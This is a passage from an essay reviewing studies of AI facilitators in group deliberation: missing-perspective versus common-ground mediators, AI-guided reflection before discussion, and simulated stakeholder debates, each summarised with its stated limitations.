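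A precise statement can also misrepresent the group. Suppose three cleaners outvote a teacher and the café owner, and the group's statement reads, "We believe the minimum wage should rise to $30 immediately." The statement is clear, but "we" wrongly includes the two who voted against it, and more detail about the wage wouldn't correct that. Publishing the level of support alongside the statement would help, as would a short dissent in the minority's own words.

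Organisers can also check for hidden disputes before they publish by asking participants the kind of question DELTA uses. If the answers conflict, the group can revise the text or record the dispute. The group may lose little by doing this, since Dong and colleagues found no sign that vaguer statements reliably win broader support.

### A facilitator that voices missing views

A mediator that looks for common ground can find it only among the people present. This matters if they already lean the same way, because like-minded people often become more extreme when they talk to one another. Sunstein called this the law of group polarisation. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI system could counteract it by supplying the arguments a group lacked.

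They recruited 16 master's students in the Netherlands and divided them into groups of four. The students discussed two climate policies, one requiring homeowners to improve the energy performance of their buildings and the other expanding offshore wind power in the North Sea. Each group had two 15-minute sessions, each with a different AI facilitator:

- The **common-ground facilitator** summarised what the group agreed and disagreed on, and suggested a compromise or a next step.
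- The **missing-perspective facilitator** chose a type of person whose views nobody had expressed, and presented counterarguments from that person's point of view. Xia and colleagues built these personas from a national survey of more than 12,000 people.

Both facilitators intervened after every two and a half minutes of discussion, and both could draw on the same collection of evidence.

With the common-ground facilitator, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, most clearly a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. With the missing-perspective facilitator, most groups became more moderate. Students also rated this facilitator higher for introducing and balancing arguments (5.17 versus 3.98) and thought it helped them understand opinions different from their own. They rated the common-ground facilitator higher for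 finding common ground, and saw little difference between the two in promoting respect or empathy.

Xia and colleagues call these findings descriptive rather than conclusive, and four groups are far too few to establish an effect. The groups' starting positions also differed between conditions. Every session had a facilitator, so the experiment can't show whether the search for common ground pushed the two groups towards the extreme or they would have moved there anyway.

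The study still illustrates a problem that better wording can't solve. If nobody in a group would have to pay for home insulation, the group's statement could be precise and unanimous but omit the main objection. A simulated homeowner might raise that objection, but would be a poor substitute for a real one, because a survey-based persona can't show whether real homeowners would accept a proposed compromise.

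### Reflection before discussion

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of a system with a different aim, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Their AI system talks to each person before the group's discussion and asks questions, in line with the approach Revel and Pénigaud proposed. It writes no statement and takes no part in the discussion. Bakker, who worked on the Habermas Machine, is one of the researchers.

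The trial involved 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. They discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on the public health programme Medicaid to work, or allowing the police to use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, each group's members spent seven minutes on one of these activities:

- **AI-guided reflection:** a chatbot helped them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason.
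- **Written reflection:** they answered similar questions on their own.
- **No reflection:** they watched an unrelated video.

They then discussed the policy with one another in a text chat. A language model scored each relevant message on measures such as how well it justified a position and how it treated counterarguments.

Discussions after AI-guided reflection scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those after the video and 0.27 higher than those after written reflection. These effects are fairly small, and the first means that about 62% of the groups with AI-guided reflection did better than the median group without reflection. The benefit came from groups whose members had started on different sides. In one-sided groups, scores were similar in all three conditions.

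Gemma 4 both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to ways of arguing that it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's, had people check a random sample of 108 messages, and reported good agreement. Ratings of whole discussions by people who didn't know which groups had used the chatbot would be stronger evidence.

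Immediately after reflecting, people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for their opponents, and a better understanding of their reasons, than people who had reflected in writing. Most such differences faded after the discussion, perhaps because talking to real opponents gave everyone similar benefits. Written reflection left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

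The trial is most relevant to the objection about fixed preferences. Before any discussion, 30.1% of the people who used the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% after written reflection and 17.4% after the video. By the end, the average size of the change was about the same in all three conditions. The chatbot seems to have led people to reconsider earlier, but not to change their minds more overall.

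Opinions within groups also moved closer together during the discussion, although nobody had asked for a joint statement. On a seven-point scale, the distance between a group's most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points after AI-guided reflection, 0.45 after written reflection and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues don't report whether these reductions differed significantly from each other. The results still suggest that people can converge by answering one another's arguments, without a mediator that optimises for agreement.

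The trial didn't test whether better discussions lead to more specific conclusions, but one participant in a group that had used the chatbot proposed replacing live facial recognition with searches after a crime, backed by a warrant. A mediator could turn a suggestion like that into a precise statement, so reflection might be useful before drafting as well as instead of it.

### Reporting that no agreement emerged

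Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, go further and include the failure to agree in the results. Their system is meant to show policymakers the trade-offs in a proposal. A language model lists people the policy would affect, giving each a demographic background and a set of values. Agents playing these people then debate proposals under formal rules. For instance, an objection must quote the argument it attacks, and a side that doesn't answer an objection concedes the point. The system reports the surviving proposals and the remaining disagreements, and assesses each position under several value systems, including the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

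The result depends heavily on the initial list. If the model leaves job-seekers out of a debate about the minimum wage, nobody may ask whether a rise would make it harder for them to find work.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe the system but report no measurements of how well it identifies real disputes. They also warn that its results are not a consultation with the population. This warning matters because simulated agents can disagree either less or more than people do. The agents that Shao tested converged more than people on a logic puzzle, but less in a few discussions about AI in hiring. A deadlock between simulated cleaners and café owners may therefore suggest questions to ask real ones, but it can't show that real ones would fail to agree.
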